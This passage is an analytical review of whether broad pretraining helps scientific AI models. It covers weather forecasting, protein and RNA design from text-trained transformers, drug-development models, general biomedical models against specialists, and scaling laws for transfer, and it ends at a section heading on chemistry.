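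A smaller, simpler model can do about as well as a larger one. *SPUS* (2025) pretrained a network with 36 million parameters and compared it with a much larger Poseidon model on six tasks. The smaller network did better on three, tied on one and did worse on two, one of them by a tiny margin. Other developers are trying to cover more kinds of physical systems. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) cites several recent examples, including Walrus, a 2025 model for many kinds of fluids and other continuous materials.

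### Adding datasets to a weather model

Weather and climate models also solve PDEs, but forecasters can check their predictions against what happened. Much of the training data comes from ERA5, a reanalysis that combines past observations with a physics model to estimate the state of the atmosphere hour by hour. There is only one real history of the weather, so developers who want more data have to use simulations.

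*ClimaX* (Nguyen, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2023) was among the first large models pretrained this way, using five sources of climate simulations before fine-tuning on ERA5. It made better regional forecasts for North America and better predictions of average conditions several weeks ahead than the same design trained from scratch. This was a matched test of pretraining, but it didn't show whether five sources were better than one.

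Microsoft's Aurora provides that kind of evidence. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter design on five mixtures of data for the same number of steps. They then tested the models, without fine-tuning, on a year of ERA5 data that none had trained on.

| Training data | Accuracy on ERA5 |
|---|---|
| ERA5 only | Baseline |
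| ERA5 and two climate simulations | Better on nearly everything except temperature near the ground |
| The above and European forecasts | Better still near the surface and at the heights those forecasts cover |
| A more selective mixture with wider coverage of the atmosphere | Best overall |
| All ten datasets | Often worse than ERA5 only |

The gain from the first few additions is clear positive transfer, because ERA5 was the target and the baseline model trained only on it. That model went through ERA5 about 13 times, so it wasn't short of training. The extra data helped most with extreme values at the surface, reducing some errors by up to 35%, perhaps because simulations contain rare events that the historical record lacks.

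Bodnar and colleagues suggest several reasons why training on all ten datasets hurt performance. One of the added datasets was coarser than the rest, another covered only the lower atmosphere, and a mixture that large may need longer training. Longer training would fix only the last of these problems, and the team did not test the explanations separately.

The Aurora team tested model size separately, training models with 113 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the best data mixture. With equal computing time, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the error by about 6%. This gain is modest, but it can't be compared directly with the gains from data, which the team measured differently. The team didn't train small models on the other mixtures, so the results don't show whether extra datasets would harm a small weather model, as they harmed the small models of atoms.

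Fine-tuning gave larger gains. Aurora's pretraining data contained no air pollution measurements, but pretraining still lowered the errors of its pollution forecasts by an average of 54% compared with training from scratch. Wind carries pollutants, so learning about wind would plausibly help. For weather forecasts on a finer grid, where the data went back only to 2016, the average improvement was 25%. Both figures may be somewhat inflated because a smaller model trained from scratch might have been a stronger baseline, as with PhysiX.

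### Aurora and specialist forecasters

Aurora was more accurate than GraphCast, Google DeepMind's specialist AI weather model, on 94% of measures in the detailed comparison, though GraphCast was often better at predicting humidity one to three days ahead. GraphCast trained mainly on ERA5 and has only 37 million parameters, so Aurora's lead reflects its size and design as well as its broader training data. Aurora also matched or beat one leading physics-based system on 74% of air pollution measures and another on 86% of ocean wave measures.

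Since GraphCast appeared in 2023, weather agencies have introduced their own specialist AI models. Lee's *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the US agency NOAA began using one that needs 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based model. AIFS, a model from the European weather centre ECMWF, predicts the paths of tropical cyclones up to 20% better than the centre's physics-based model. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced an experimental extension of AI forecasts to six weeks.

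Aurora starts each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of current conditions that a conventional system produces from observations and a short forecast. ECMWF is also trying to remove this step, and its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a model that works directly from observations and is now being brought into real-time use.

Aurora's wins over GraphCast don't show that it would beat these newer specialists, but it is still a useful starting point. *Xaurora* (2026) adapts Aurora to generate forecasts in a new way and describes the original model as competitive with leading AI and physics-based systems.

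Physics-based models still have an advantage in the most dangerous weather. Lee describes a May 2026 study in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat GraphCast and two other specialist AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Aurora's gains on extreme values suggest that training on simulated weather could narrow that gap, but Aurora was not one of the three AI models Lee names.

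## Does training on ordinary text help with molecules and biological sequences?

Training on ordinary text often helps a transformer, the network design behind most language models, learn about molecules and biological sequences. When researchers start the same network from text-trained weights and from random ones, the text-trained version usually does better. It may still do worse than specialist models, but it has a better chance of beating them when part of the question is in words.

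Training on text could help in two ways. Proteins, DNA and molecules can be written as strings of letters, so a model that has learned to relate distant words may reuse the same computations on those strings. Text also contains facts about diseases, cells and drugs, which a model could use when a question mentions them. The drug-assay networks described earlier had neither advantage, because they learned only from molecular structures and test results.

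### Reading proteins with frozen weights

In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested whether the computations that GPT-2, a small language model, learned from text could also be used on other kinds of data. They froze the layers that combine information from different positions in a sequence, and trained only the input and output layers and some minor settings on each new task. The model could therefore relate one amino acid to another only through connections it had learned from text.

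In the protein task, the model had to assign a string of amino acids to one of 1,195 folds, or overall shapes. The test proteins came from evolutionary groups that were not in the training data.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen, trained on text | 12.7% |
| Frozen, random weights with the text-trained model's averages and spreads | 11.0% |
| Frozen, ordinary random weights | 9.3% |
| Frozen, trained on a memory exercise | 7.8% |
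| Frozen, trained on images | 7.5% |
| Transformer with all weights trained on proteins | 9% |
| LSTM with all weights trained on proteins | 12% |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Text was the only kind of pretraining that beat ordinary random weights on this task. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because both consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar.

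For the second row, the researchers measured the average and spread of the text-trained weights in each layer, then drew new random weights to match. This preserved none of the connections learned from text, but it recovered half of the 3.4-point gain. Part of the benefit may therefore come from weights of a suitable size rather than from anything specific to language.

The last two rows are also weak baselines. Lu and colleagues took both figures from an earlier paper, whose transformer was smaller than GPT-2. Even so, the LSTM came within a point of the text-trained model.

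### What changed when others tuned the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Lu and colleagues used the same rate for every transformer they trained, except on the protein task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, reran four of the other tasks with a wide range of rates and averaged three runs for each result. The table gives the accuracy at the best rate.

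| Task | Frozen, random | Frozen, text-trained | All weights trained, random start | All weights trained, text start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on nested lists | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Small photographs | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| The same photographs in grey, one pixel at a time | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

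Lu and colleagues reported that a network with frozen text-trained weights could match a fully trained one. With a properly tuned learning rate, freezing hurt performance on all four tasks. The original learning rate was just below the point at which the fully trained networks' performance collapsed, so a slightly lower rate would have reversed the conclusion.

The results support pretraining on text more strongly than they support freezing the weights. With the weights frozen, text-trained models beat randomly initialized ones on all four tasks. When all the weights could change, text pretraining helped on two tasks and made little difference on the other two.

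Rothermel and colleagues did not rerun the protein task because the released code didn't support it. Lu and colleagues got only 10.5% when they trained all of GPT-2's weights on proteins, but they hadn't adjusted the learning rate for that test. With good tuning, that model might have passed 12.7%, and so might one that started from random weights.

### Newer comparisons of starting weights

Two 2026 projects compared text-trained and random starting weights on scientific tasks and trained the whole network. One is LOGOS, the model that designs molecules to fit a protein pocket. Li and colleagues also tested which text-trained parts were responsible for its better (lower) binding scores.

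| Parts that started from text-trained weights | Binding score |
|---|---|
| None | −6.91 |
| Input layer | −6.78 |
| Input and middle layers | −7.21 |
| All layers | −7.43 |

The input layer stores a list of numbers for each token, which roughly represents what the model has learned about that token in isolation. Reusing only this layer didn't help. Most of the gain came when the researchers also reused the middle layers, which relate tokens to one another. That supports the idea of shared machinery, although differences as small as the one between the first two rows could be due to chance.

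Gautam, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for the same idea in *Designing RNAs with Language Models*. An RNA molecule folds when some of its letters pair up, and their model had to find a sequence that folds into a given shape. They started from a text-trained model with half a billion parameters and replaced its input and output layers with new ones for the four RNA letters and a few other symbols. This discarded everything the old input layer had learned about particular letters or words, so any benefit from the text training had to come from the layers in between.

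After training on 10 million examples, the model made 10,000 attempts at each of 100 test shapes. Its best attempts had an average probability of about 0.55 of folding into the right shape. The same network learned more slowly and did substantially worse when it started from random weights. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the text-trained model reached 0.586, slightly better than the best conventional search program at 0.580.

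But the random-start networks may have been poor baselines. Gautam and colleagues also tried a simple rule that picks letters with fixed probabilities, and with a moderate number of attempts, it beat another transformer they had trained from scratch. A network that does worse than this rule after training on 10 million examples was probably trained badly.

Their finished model is also a specialist, since it can output only RNA. So a developer can benefit from training on text without releasing a model with broad abilities, but someone has to train the general model first.

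Results with recordings of brain activity are mixed. *NLP4Neuro* (2025) used language models to predict an animal's tail movements from these recordings. Text-trained weights helped BERT and a DeepSeek model but not GPT-2. The test fine-tuned the models only briefly, which favours those that start from pretrained weights.

A more general problem with all these comparisons is that a transformer with random weights can be a weak baseline. *DNA Language Models* (2026) shows this with models pretrained on DNA instead of text. On one set of tasks, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the transformer DNABERT-2 scored 56.0 with pretraining and 42.3 without it. ConvNova, a convolutional network, scored 55.0 either way. Pretraining had mostly made up for a weakness that the convolutional network didn't have. A text-trained transformer could likewise score much higher than the same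 transformer trained from random weights and still be no better than a simpler network trained only on the target data.

There are also reasons to doubt the analogy with language. In *From Sentences to Sequences*, Liu, Shen and Chen (2025) argue that the units of biological sequences depend on one another in fundamentally different ways from words. They treat a molecule's three-dimensional structure as the equivalent of a sentence's meaning, and find that predicting a sequence one unit at a time can still work.

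### Mixing human languages with DNA and proteins

Wang (2025) tested whether a model trained on both text and biological data could discover the genetic code by treating it like translation. Wang trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on DNA, proteins and up to seven human languages, then fine-tuned them to judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing. The models then had to judge whether a stretch of DNA encodes a given protein, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The training data contained no matched DNA–protein pairs.

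In one test, some of the wrong proteins were altered copies of the right one. In the other, they were unrelated proteins of similar length.

| Pretraining data | Some altered proteins | Unrelated proteins |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 57% | 55% |
| DNA, proteins and English | 59% | 68% |
| DNA, proteins, English and Chinese | 67% | 63% |
| DNA, proteins and four languages | 66% | 63% |
| DNA, proteins and seven languages | 73% | 76% |

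More languages seem to help, but the scores depend heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the initial random choices in training. Wang trained two seven-language models that differed only in their seed. One scored 73% and 71% on the two tests, while the other scored 67% and 76%. The last row of the table appears to combine the better score on each test.

Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds made the result look even weaker. Only 1% of runs scored above 70% on the first test, and 9% did on the second. Most were barely better than guessing. Wang also swapped the yes and no labels if a model scored below 50%, so even a model that had learned nothing would usually score above 50%. The highest accuracy, 81%, came from fine-tuning on pairs of Chinese and Korean sentences, but that run was chosen by its test score as the best of 100 for one of many language combinations.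 Wang concludes that the seed mattered more than the language.

A more direct comparison of models with and without text left out the sentence fine-tuning. The best scores on the two tests were 63% and 58% for a model trained only on DNA and proteins, 67% and 69% with English added, and 69% and 68% with all seven languages. Text may have added 4 to 11 points, but these are again the best of 100 tries, and the models with text had more training data. Training directly on matched pairs gave 94% and 99%, so a developer who has such pairs would have little use for the indirect method.

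### Can a drug model use what it has read?

The second possible benefit, knowledge stated in text, is harder to isolate. In *Tx-LLM*, Zambrano Chaves, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 language model on 709 datasets covering 66 tasks in drug development. The tasks included predicting whether a molecule is toxic and whether a clinical trial will lead to approval. Each example was a written question with a few sentences of background, and any molecules or proteins appeared as strings of letters.

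Tx-LLM beat the best published result on 22 tasks and came within 10% of it on another 21. Its median result was better than the best published one when the input combined molecules with text, such as the name of a disease or cell type, but worse for every other type of input, including molecule strings alone and protein sequences alone.

The team suggests that PaLM-2 had learned useful facts about diseases and cells from text. For example, the best published model for predicting trial approval represents each disease as a point in a network of interactions, which may hold less information than PaLM-2 had learned. This explanation is plausible, but the specialist models may simply have been weaker on these tasks. None of the team's ablations tested the explanation directly by replacing disease names with arbitrary codes, which would let the model tell diseases apart but not use what it had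 learned about them from text.

In one ablation, removing the background sentences made results worse on 49 of the 66 tasks. But those sentences also identified the experiment in each question. One task covers many toxicity tests on the same molecules, and without the background, the input didn't specify which test's result to predict.

Whatever PaLM-2 had learned from text, it wasn't enough by itself. The fine-tuned model beat the original on 63 of the 66 tasks.

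### Did protein data improve predictions for molecules?

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also tested whether data on other kinds of drugs helped with small molecules. They fine-tuned the smaller version of PaLM-2 once on all the datasets and once on only the small-molecule datasets. The model trained on all the datasets did better on 43 of the 56 small-molecule datasets.

They checked this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the absolute difference between the two models' scores, here as a share of their average, and then compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. The p-value was 0.000014, so the result would be very unlikely if neither model had an advantage. However, the test assumes that the datasets are independent, and many of them measure related properties. Neither the p-value nor the count of wins shows how large the typical improvement was.

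The experiment also doesn't show that the model learned something from proteins that applies to molecules. The team raises the possibility that both kinds of string instead look so unlike ordinary text that any extra training away from text helps. They could have tested this by replacing the added data with shuffled protein sequences, much as Caruana shuffled laboratory results.

It is also unclear whether the narrower training set included the datasets that pair a molecule with a protein it might bind to. If it didn't, the broader model had more molecules to learn from as well as more proteins, and may have had an unfair advantage on those datasets.

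A second comparison is less convincing. The team compared three models on 22 datasets about toxicity and how the body handles drugs. The model trained on everything was best on 11, the one trained on all the small-molecule data on 4, and the one trained on just those 22 datasets on 7. The team suggests that adding other kinds of drug may help more than adding more small-molecule data. But if the models were equally good, each would win about seven times, and a split this uneven could easily happen by chance.

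### TxGemma and the cost of keeping general knowledge

*TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) followed up with smaller, openly released models based on Google's Gemma-2. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, beat the best specialist models on 26 of the 66 tasks and was near or above them on 50. It also beat the larger Tx-LLM on 45 tasks, but the two started from different language models, so the improvement isn't evidence about the effect of broader training.

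TxGemma did better than MolE, a specialist model that reads molecules as graphs, on 10 of 22 tasks, all of them yes/no questions. MolE did better on all nine tasks that required a number or a ranking by size, and on six of those the gap was larger than TxGemma's margin of uncertainty. On solubility, for example, TxGemma's average error was 0.91 and MolE's was 0.78. TxGemma may have done worse on these nine tasks partly because it gives numerical answers by choosing from a fixed set of ranges.

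Wang and colleagues also found a possible limit on how much a model can use what it has read about drugs. While looking for leaked test answers, they compared TxGemma's internal representation of a molecule's string with its representations of the molecule's chemical name and of a wrong name. The right name was no closer than the wrong one. They used systematic chemical names, and the match might be closer for everyday drug names. If the model doesn't connect a drug's string with its name, it can't easily apply facts it has read about the drug when a question gives only the string. Disease names appear in questions much as they do in ordinary text, which could explain why Tx-LLM did best on tasks that included them.

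Earlier training on drug data helped TxGemma learn a related task. With less than 10% of the new training data, it predicted serious side effects in clinical trials as well as Gemma-2 did with all of it. Both models had already learned from general text, so this gain came from the drug data.

Specialising also reduced general knowledge. On a test covering 57 subjects, the original Gemma-2 scored 75.4% and TxGemma 53.6%. A chat version trained on 30% drug data and 70% general instructions scored 73.9%, but its results on the drug tasks were typically 11% worse than TxGemma's. LOGOS showed a similar trade-off when its developers added text to its training data. TxGemma's trade-off may not have come from the two abilities competing for capacity, because both versions trained on the same total amount of data and the chat version therefore saw less than a third as much drug data.

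Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by keeping the two abilities in separate models. Wang and colleagues connected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to 18 tools that included TxGemma. Its accuracy on difficult chemistry and biology questions rose from 17.9% to 20.1%. The other tools included web and literature searches, so TxGemma may have contributed only part of that gain.

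## Do general biomedical models beat task specialists?

General biomedical models beat specialists on some tasks and lose on others, and the published comparisons rarely show whether broader training caused the difference. The two perform roughly equally on chest X-rays, while models trained only on pathology still lead on most pathology tests. In cell biology, very simple formulas have matched or beaten models pretrained on millions of cells.

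### How one model reads scans, slides, DNA and notes

Like Gato, a general biomedical model turns every kind of input into tokens, which a language model then reads together with a written question.

| Data | What a general model receives | A typical specialist |
|---|---|---|
| CT or MRI scan | A stack of flat images | A network that outlines organs or tumours in 3D |
| Pathology slide | A sample of small patches | An image network trained only on tissue |
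| Sequenced DNA | The sequencing data drawn as an image | A program that only finds genetic variants |
| Notes and records | Text | A network that predicts one outcome, such as Caruana's for pneumonia |

Converting the data can lose information. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Google, describes a model that takes at most 85 slices of a scan and 126 patches of a slide. If a slide has more patches, the software picks 126 at random, so the model could miss a small tumour. CT scans also record a wider range of densities than an ordinary image can show, so the software makes three versions of each slice, which emphasise overall outlines, soft tissue and the brain, and combines them as the red, green and blue channels of one image.

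*Super-Generalist* (2026) describes nnU-Net, one of the most successful designs for outlining structures in medical images, as highly accurate. But training a specialist like this typically requires scans that experts have labelled point by point, and a new task often means collecting new labels and starting again.

### Med-PaLM M and its 14 tasks

*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Tu, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google's Med-PaLM M. Like Tx-LLM, it started from a general model, which in this case had learned from web text, photographs and robot tasks. The researchers fine-tuned versions with 12, 84 and 562 billion parameters on 14 tasks at once, using over a million examples. The table gives some of the results out of 100, where higher is better. The F1 score falls when a model misses real cases or raises false alarms.

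| Task | Best earlier result | Med-PaLM M |
|---|---|---|
| US medical exam questions (accuracy) | 86.5 | 69.7 |
| Questions about radiology images (word overlap) | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Findings in chest X-ray reports (F1) | 44.2 | 53.6 |
| Chest X-ray classification (AUC) | 81.3 | 79.1 |
| Mammogram classification (AUC) | 64.5 | 71.8 |
| Small insertions and deletions in DNA (F1) | 99.4 | 97.0 |

Med-PaLM M beat the best earlier result on five of the 12 tasks where a comparison was possible. On the DNA task, it scored 2.4 points below the specialist, which left it about five times as far from a perfect score.

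The specialists' scores came from earlier publications, so the specialists differed from Med-PaLM M in tuning and design. Tu and colleagues also reported the best of their three model sizes for each measure, which slightly favors Med-PaLM M. As with Gato, these scores don't show whether learning the tasks together improved performance on any of them.

In one ablation, Tu and colleagues tested transfer by retraining the 84-billion-parameter version without chest X-ray classification. The version trained with classification scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher on all nine measures of chest X-ray report writing. They present this as positive transfer between the two tasks, but they never removed report writing, so the experiment can't show whether it helped classification.

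Classification training had mixed results even on classification, raising the AUC from 73.9 to 78.4 but lowering the F1 from 44.0 to 36.8. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can rise while yes-or-no predictions get worse if the model predicts yes too rarely or too often.

This is weak evidence that training across domains helps. Both tasks use the same collection of X-rays and concern many of the same abnormalities, so classification works much like the extra outputs in Caruana's networks. The gains are also small, and Tu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. To find out whether skin photographs or DNA improved the reports, they would have had to compare Med-PaLM M with a copy trained only on chest X-rays.

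### BiomedGPT and the effect of a narrower start

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) pretrained BiomedGPT, a much smaller model with up to 182 million parameters, on medical images and text, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each dataset. It matched or beat the previous best result in 16 of 25 experiments. Since each finished copy is a specialist, these results are evidence about broad pretraining, not about whether one set of weights can handle every task.

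The team found both positive and negative transfer in its ablations. Leaving out the pretraining exercise of filling in missing parts of images improved results on text tasks. Leaving out the equivalent exercise for text worsened results on every task, including image classification. The drop in image classification may be weak evidence about medical knowledge, because the model has to write its classifications as words.

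Another version, pretrained only on chest X-rays, did 8.1% worse than the full BiomedGPT on skin images and 15.2% worse on questions about CT scans. But it had learned from about 17,000 X-rays, while the full model had almost 600,000 images and a great deal of text. The team had also dropped two pretraining tasks for the X-ray version. The losses therefore combine the effects of less variety, less data and simpler training. The experiment also didn't test whether adding skin images improves predictions for chest X-rays, which the developer of a specialist model would want to know.

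*Scaling Up Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger versions of BiomedGPT generally did better, but that the largest still scored below the best published result on two of three image question-answering benchmarks.

The evidence on clinical prediction is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues used admission notes to predict which patients would die in hospital, BiomedGPT was over 15% more accurate than two other biomedical language models, but neither of those was a specialist tuned on hospital records. The same two models scored only 42% and 49% when classifying patient-trial matches into three groups, compared with BiomedGPT's 85%, which suggests they were weak baselines for this kind of work.

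### MedGemma against narrower models

*MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) provides better comparisons. It tests MedSigLIP, the part of Google's MedGemma that processes images, against networks Google had built for single fields. All the scores are AUCs.

| Field | MedSigLIP | Single-field network |
|---|---|---|
| Skin (79 conditions) | 0.881 | 0.843 |
| Chest X-rays (average of 13 findings) | 0.844 | 0.824 |
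| Pathology (average of 8 tasks) | 0.878 | 0.897 |

MedSigLIP outperformed Google's specialist X-ray network on nine of the 13 X-ray findings, although it used much lower-resolution images. It did worse than the pathology specialist on six of the eight pathology tasks. Pathology supplied about 98% of the medical images available for training, so a shortage of slides is an unlikely reason. MedSigLIP could have had too little training on them, because medical images of all kinds made up only 2% of the training mixture. The networks differ in design and training data, so this isn't a matched comparison, but Google had little reason to neglect its own specialists.

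The same report fine-tunes the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma for individual tasks and compares it with the best published models.

| Task | Fine-tuned MedGemma | Best published model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing chest X-ray reports (F1 for findings) | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung (accuracy) | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| Classifying colon tissue (F1) | 94.5 | 97.3 |

Google tried three learning rates for MedGemma and took the other models' scores from their own papers. The scores in the first two rows are close enough to call a tie. On colon tissue, the specialist, Virchow, fell short of a perfect score by about half as much as MedGemma did. MedGemma scored only 32.8 on that task before fine-tuning, so its broad training was no substitute for examples of the task itself.

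Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, also cite ReXrank, an outside public ranking of models that write chest X-ray reports. In February 2026, MedGemma ranked first on two datasets and in the middle on two others. They acknowledge that the best pathology networks still beat MedGemma on several tasks.

*Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025) describes a growing trend in pathology toward even narrower models, built for particular clinical uses within a single organ system. In radiology, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 63 studies in which broadly pretrained models were competitive at outlining structures in two-dimensional images but struggled with three-dimensional CT and MRI scans.

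MedGemma 1.5 added support for whole scans and slides in April 2026. Google compared it with the best outside result on each of four tasks. It was better at locating anatomy in chest X-rays and almost matched the best result at describing pathology slides (49.4 against 49.8). It was somewhat worse at judging how X-rays had changed over time, and much worse at answering questions about hospital notes (80% against at least 95%).

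The model improved on some older tasks and got worse on others. Its accuracy in grading diabetic eye disease rose from 65% to 77%, while its score for questions about one set of radiology images fell from 72 to 60. Google had changed the prompts as well as adding data, so the drop may not be negative transfer.

On written medical questions, the strongest competitors to biomedical models are now general-purpose models. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered 95% of the US exam questions correctly, compared with 69% for the far smaller MedGemma 1.5. On MRI classification, MedGemma 1.5 scored higher, at 65% to Gemini's 56%. But MedGemma had trained on scans from the same source as the test, so its lead may reflect familiarity with that source as much as medical skill.

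*PsychiatryBench*, a 2026 test of language models, found a similar split within one specialty. MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and was particularly good at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 82% on writing management plans, compared with 96% for the best general-purpose model.

### Simple formulas and single-cell models

Models of cells need separate treatment because their breadth is mostly within one field. AlphaGenome predicts signals from DNA letters, whereas single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in each of millions of cells. Their developers hoped the models would learn how genes affect one another and could then predict what happens when researchers switch a gene on or off (a perturbation).

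Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such models and two other neural networks. Their first dataset covered 100 genes switched on one at a time and 124 pairs switched on together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other pairs. The simplest serious competitor just added the two separate effects:

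activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

For example, if a third gene's activity is normally 5, rises to 7 with A and to 6 with B, the formula predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. The formula doesn't use the training pairs, yet every neural network had a substantially larger error.

The formula can't predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum of the two individual effects. A complex model should be most useful in these cases. The dataset contained 5,035 interactions, but none of the models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted normal activity.

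The second test used genes that the models had never seen perturbed, in three other datasets. Here the team compared the networks with the average of the training results and with a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the activity of every measured gene after every perturbation. Each row of G represents a measured gene as ten numbers, and each row of P represents a perturbed gene in the same way. W links G to P, and b holds each measured gene's average activity. No neural network consistently beat either baseline.

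Because G and P can come from any source, the team could also use this model to measure transfer. When they took G from the pretrained models scGPT or scFoundation, predictions beat the average but did not consistently beat a linear model that used only the training data. When they took P from perturbation experiments in a separate dataset, usually on another type of cell, predictions beat every other method. Pretraining therefore helped, but mainly when the data came from the same kind of experiment as the test, and pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells added little.

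The comparison seems fair to the neural networks. The team mostly used the developers' default settings and asked the developers to review the code. But the team limited fine-tuning to three days, so scFoundation made only five passes through the data. The four datasets also come from a few laboratory cell lines, so the results may not hold for healthy tissue.

Later work has mostly agreed. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer reported a similar result in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. The nearest thing to a rebuttal is *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review that points to newer tests with scoring measures on which the pretrained models do better, and describes the question as open.

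Newer models may also be improving. *CellMSA* (2026) reports more accurate predictions than two other pretrained models and raw gene measurements when all used the same prediction module, but it doesn't list a simple average as a baseline. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), no model was best throughout, but two that describe genes with numbers derived from language models did well on two datasets. That would fit the idea that facts stated in text can help with biology, although the same models did not lead on the largest dataset.

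### Combining evidence about one patient

Specialist models can be more accurate than a general model on every task and still miss a diagnosis that depends on several results. Tu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads mammograms but can't use a patient's genetic tests or medical history.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a suspicious scan and an abnormal blood test are each six times as likely in people who have it. Either result alone raises the probability to 40%. Together they raise it to 80%, if the results are otherwise unrelated. Two specialist models that each use only one of the results would both report 40%, which might be below the threshold for treatment.

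Combining the two probabilities doesn't require a general model, because a short formula can do it. But the formula fails when the results are related. If the same harmless inflammation can cause both results, 80% is too high, and a model needs records of patients who had both tests to learn the right figure. Training on one group's scans and another group's blood tests would not provide those records, however broad the training data.

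Existing models have had limited training in this. Med-PaLM M learned to interpret a skin photograph together with the patient's history, but none of its training examples contained more than one image. When Tu and colleagues gave it two views of the same chest, its reports were about as good as with one. MedGemma outperformed its general base model on AgentClinic, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and makes a diagnosis. The 27-billion-parameter version got 56% of one set of cases right, compared with 51% for the base model, but all the evidence was provided as text.

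Sellergren and colleagues argue that a flexible model can connect different facts about a patient even where a specialist scores higher on a single task. That is plausible, but their tests don't compare MedGemma with a group of specialists whose results are combined into one prediction. Tu and colleagues mention a similar alternative, in which a language model calls on specialist systems as tools. A fair test would give the general model and the group of specialists the same patients' scans, slides and notes, and score only the final diagnosis.

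## Do tasks with little data gain the most?

Tasks with little data often gain the most from training on other data, but there are many exceptions. Some pretrained models help most on large datasets, and a well-tuned specialist model can be hard to beat even when its data are scarce.

The usual argument that tasks with little data gain the most builds on Baxter's point that a task needs fewer examples of its own when other tasks help to train the shared features. A chemist's 50 solubility measurements are too few to train a network to find useful features from scratch, but they may be enough to train it to predict solubility from features learned on other tasks. With 50,000 measurements, the network can learn features from the solubility data alone, and these will probably suit solubility better.

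Scarce data also make unsuitable features more harmful, because a network with few examples has little chance to correct them. When Rosenstein and colleagues combined different people's decisions about meetings, both the benefit and the harm shrank as they used more of the target person's own decisions. By this argument, transfer should have larger effects when data are scarce, whether helpful or harmful.

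### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, starting some from scratch and others from weights pretrained on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it roughly follows

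D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The table applies the formula to a model with 40 million parameters.

| Python used for fine-tuning | Extra Python that pretraining is worth | Total, as a multiple of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
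| 300,000 characters | 142 million characters | 476 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 |

The amount transferred more than doubles from the first row to the last. But the fine-tuning data grow a hundredfold, so pretraining multiplies the data by a much smaller factor in the last row.

These figures are approximate. For the first row, the paper's plot shows a multiple of about 1,000. The formula applies only when data are scarce, which the paper defines as at most a tenth of the data needed to come within 1% of the best possible loss. The last row may fall outside that range.

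Larger models benefit more from pretraining. In this formula, making a model ten times larger increases the gain about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. Models trained from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python code stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained ones kept improving.

Pretraining data also helps more when it is more closely related to the target task. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the formula gives about 545 million characters for the first row, up from 142 million.

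Pretraining could hurt performance when there was plenty of Python data. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to adapt poorly to the new data. They did not check whether better tuning would prevent it. They tested only Python as the target, so the numbers may be very different for molecules or DNA.

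*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula, with its own values of α and β:

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, G is the transfer gap and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Even with unlimited pretraining data, the loss stays G × f^−β above E, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce that excess. A large transfer gap means that the pretraining data are a poor substitute for data on the task itself.

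This formula implies that a given increase in pretraining is equivalent to multiplying the fine-tuning data by the same factor at every dataset size, but in the table that factor falls as the dataset grows. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the formula compares more pretraining with less, while the table compares pretraining with none.

### Small datasets in chemistry

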